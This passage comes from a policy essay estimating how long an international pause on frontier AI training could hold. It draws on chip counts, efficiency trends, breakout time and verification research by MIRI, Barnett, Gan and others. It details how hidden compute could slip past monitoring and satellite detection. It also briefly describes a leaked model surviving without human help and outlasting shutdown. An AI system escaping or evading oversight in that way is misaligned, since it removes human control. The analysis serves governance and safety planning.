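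MIRI expects the chips of countries outside an agreement to wear out and become obsolete, which would give the agreement more time, but probably not much. At the 9% annual failure rate that Meta's experience suggests, wear would extend the 5.2 years to about 5.6. Obsolescence matters even less, because an old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new, and a production stop would prevent the faster chips that would make it obsolete.

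A country that refuses to join need not hide its chips, so S includes all of them. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it could use them all for one run, five months of efficiency gains at g = 3 would bring it to 10^28 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty gives a similar estimate based on the companies' relative positions, which is that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

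The economist Li Gan is somewhat more optimistic about a lone pause. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a rival six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops. The rival initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, then slows as it closes the gap and has less to copy. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, adds only 1.3 months, while halving the rate at which ideas leak adds 2.9 months. The model's inputs are assumed, but the results suggest that a leader who wants more time should guard its methods as well as its chips.

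### What governments could still reverse

*The Closing Window* gives the fullest account of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. In it, Peter Barnett assumes a plan much like MIRI's treaty. The plan would cap training, monitor data centres, track chips and limit research, but people could keep using existing models.

The plan has to prevent the first "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses the term for a model that could cause a catastrophe, one that could substantially help to develop such a model, or one that someone could modify to do either. Running such a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so restricting it after training is much harder.

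Barnett describes 15 ways to lose control, in four groups, and rates how reversible each one is.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Training thresholds | Training methods keep improving; new approaches or longer reasoning replace large training runs | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
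| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; governments fail to deter violations |

The column for changes that are almost impossible to reverse includes every entry about dangerous models but none of the chip failures. Governments that lost track of some chips might still recover them, at great expense, but they could not make people forget a better training method. Eight of the other pathways, including all three chip failures, can directly cause someone to develop a dangerous model, so a reversible chip failure can still lead to a change that is almost impossible to reverse.

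The chip ratings may be too optimistic. The table rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but Barnett writes that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. Governments could more easily recover chips from a few hidden sites than from thousands of small owners.

Several of Barnett's recommendations would therefore limit how many organizations own chips. Governments would keep the supply chain concentrated and encourage small customers to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. New chips would have to confirm their location continuously to work. Governments would also fund monitoring technology that can withstand attacks by other states. These measures would not themselves halt AI development, and Barnett thinks they would cost relatively little now.

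Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so governments might learn that they had passed such a point only afterwards. Barnett sees this as a reason to act early, but it also means the paper cannot show whether a halt will stop being possible in 2028 or 2038. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, without probabilities or dates, and MIRI, where Barnett works, already favours a halt. The case for an immediate halt depends much more on a date than the case for modest precautions, which can be justified without one.

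### How quickly a country could break out

Nuclear negotiators use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb after breaking an agreement. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more, so that other countries could notice and respond. For AI, breakout time is how long it would take to produce a dangerous model after a violation.

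Breakout time depends mainly on the chips that inspectors already know about, because a government that left an agreement openly could use every data centre on its territory. With five million H100-equivalents, about what Google held at the end of 2025, it could perform 10^28 FLOP in 58 days. If efficiency tripled every year during a five-year halt, the same run would then take six hours in theory, though connecting the chips and preparing the data would take far longer.

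AI also differs from uranium because a capable model helps its developers build the next one. Breakout time therefore shrinks faster as the permitted models get closer to the dangerous level. Governments can lengthen it by freezing AI at a lower capability or by leaving fewer chips in use, and a stricter limit on one allows a looser limit on the other. They would also need a large margin for error. If their estimate of breakout time could be three times too long, they would have to aim for three years to be fairly confident of getting one.

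Gan's model shows how shrinking breakout time could end an agreement to pause. Both countries stop advancing, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Breakout time is how long a rival that secretly resumed would need to reach the leader's frozen position. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors must therefore detect violations faster, which costs more. In Gan's main example, both countries gain from the agreement until about month 19, when the inspections begin to cost more than the agreement is worth.

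How long the agreement lasts depends most on monitoring costs and the growth of computing power. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from 19 months to almost 32, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only 11 months. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so 19 months is not a forecast for a real treaty. Stopping chip production would largely keep the response time from shrinking, though better methods could still shorten it if research continued.

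The time needed to build data centres also affects how quickly members should be able to leave an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends a four-month notice period, which would let members resume before the outsider overtook them. Leaving MIRI's treaty would take 12 months, during which the departing country would have to help neutralise its chip clusters. This guards much better against a departing member, but it could leave law-abiding members waiting for eight months after the outsider's data centre opened, unless they had already stopped the project by other means.

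### Which control would fail first

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small dangerous training runs would have to become before each control stopped working. They expect the monitoring of known chips to keep working even if those runs become small, because inspectors watch each chip individually and can cut off a whole building's power if they have doubts. Control of production would also last. A secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, and even if simpler chips became good enough, a secret factory making them would be easier to find than the cluster it supplied. The search for hidden chips would therefore fail first.

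The dates in the table support this order. With today's methods, 2.9 million H100-equivalents would need 100 days to complete a training run of 10^28 FLOP. The table shows when efficiency gains would lower that chip count to various levels.

| Event, if F is 10^28 today | At g = 3 | At g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The run fits in a site that satellites might miss (11,600 H100-equivalents) | End of 2031 | Spring 2029 |
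| It fits in 1,000 H100-equivalents, which need no cooling towers | Early 2034 | Mid-2030 |
| It fits in the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored (16 H100-equivalents) | End of 2037 | Early 2032 |
| China makes leading-edge chips with its own EUV machines | Around 2038 | Around 2038 |

At either rate, satellites would stop being a reliable way to find dangerous projects many years before China had its own EUV supply chain. The 16-chip dates are probably too early, since such a cluster has little memory and models may not keep shrinking for a decade. The satellite dates could be too late if developers split a training run between sites. According to MIRI, small, unmonitored clusters with less than $4 billion worth of hardware in total could exceed 10^26 FLOP.

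Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the collapse of the agreement is a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project, and recommends arranging in advance for chips to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. Its comparison of the two risks seems right for the first few years of a halt, when a secret project would still need a great many chips but a change of president could end American participation in a day.

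Barnett worries more that someone could train a dangerous model before the halt or despite it. Ordinary training leaves copies of the model on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and no known method can prove to another country that all of them have been deleted. If the model had leaked and could survive without human help, even shutting down the internet might not stop it.

Chip counts and efficiency can be used to forecast when detection would fail, but no one can calculate when an agreement might be broken or a dangerous model might appear. Either could happen in any year, so the five years the formula gives for F = 10^28 is closer to a maximum than to an expected duration, assuming that size of hidden cluster and that rate of progress.

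### Signs that would change the estimate

The following measurements would justify a longer or shorter estimate. The cut-offs are rough judgements, and the years in brackets assume F = 10^28, 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents and g = 3, except where a row changes one of these values.

| What to watch | Latest value | Longer | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed for a given capability | Best guesses of 3- to 10-fold | Below 2-fold (over 8 years) | Above 10-fold (under 2.5 years) |
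| Share of the world's AI chips that governments can locate | About 27% from public sources | 99.98% (5.2 years) | Below 99% (under 1.6 years if one project has the rest) |
| H100-equivalents smuggled into China each year | About 480,000 in 2025 | Below 50,000 | Above 1 million |
| HBM capacity of China's CXMT, in wafers a month | 30,000 planned for the end of 2026 | Below 55,000 at the end of 2027 | 100,000 before the end of 2028 |
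| Chinese EUV lithography | Light sources of 15 to 100 watts | No working test chips by 2030 | A 250-watt source or test chips by 2028 |
| Largest model trained over the ordinary internet | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Below 10^24 in 2028 | Above 10^25 by 2028 |
| Working days on which Codex contributors completed very demanding code | 8% in the second quarter of 2026 | Below 16% a year later | Above 32% a year later |

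The manufacturing signs are the easiest to follow, because toolmakers announce orders and new factories take years to build. These signs matter most if China does not join the halt. A tenfold efficiency gain, however, would shorten the estimate by two years at g = 3 even if China joined.

Efficiency is much harder to observe. A company can find a better training method months before it releases a model, and may never publish the method. Public benchmarks also miss many important abilities, so a government that relied on them could be a year behind. Barnett recommends that companies report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks to governments, that the law protect employees who reveal problems, and that governments consider resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Such inspectors could see a sudden fall in training costs before outsiders could. That would make g the easiest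 of the three inputs to update, though F would remain a guess until someone trained a dangerous model.
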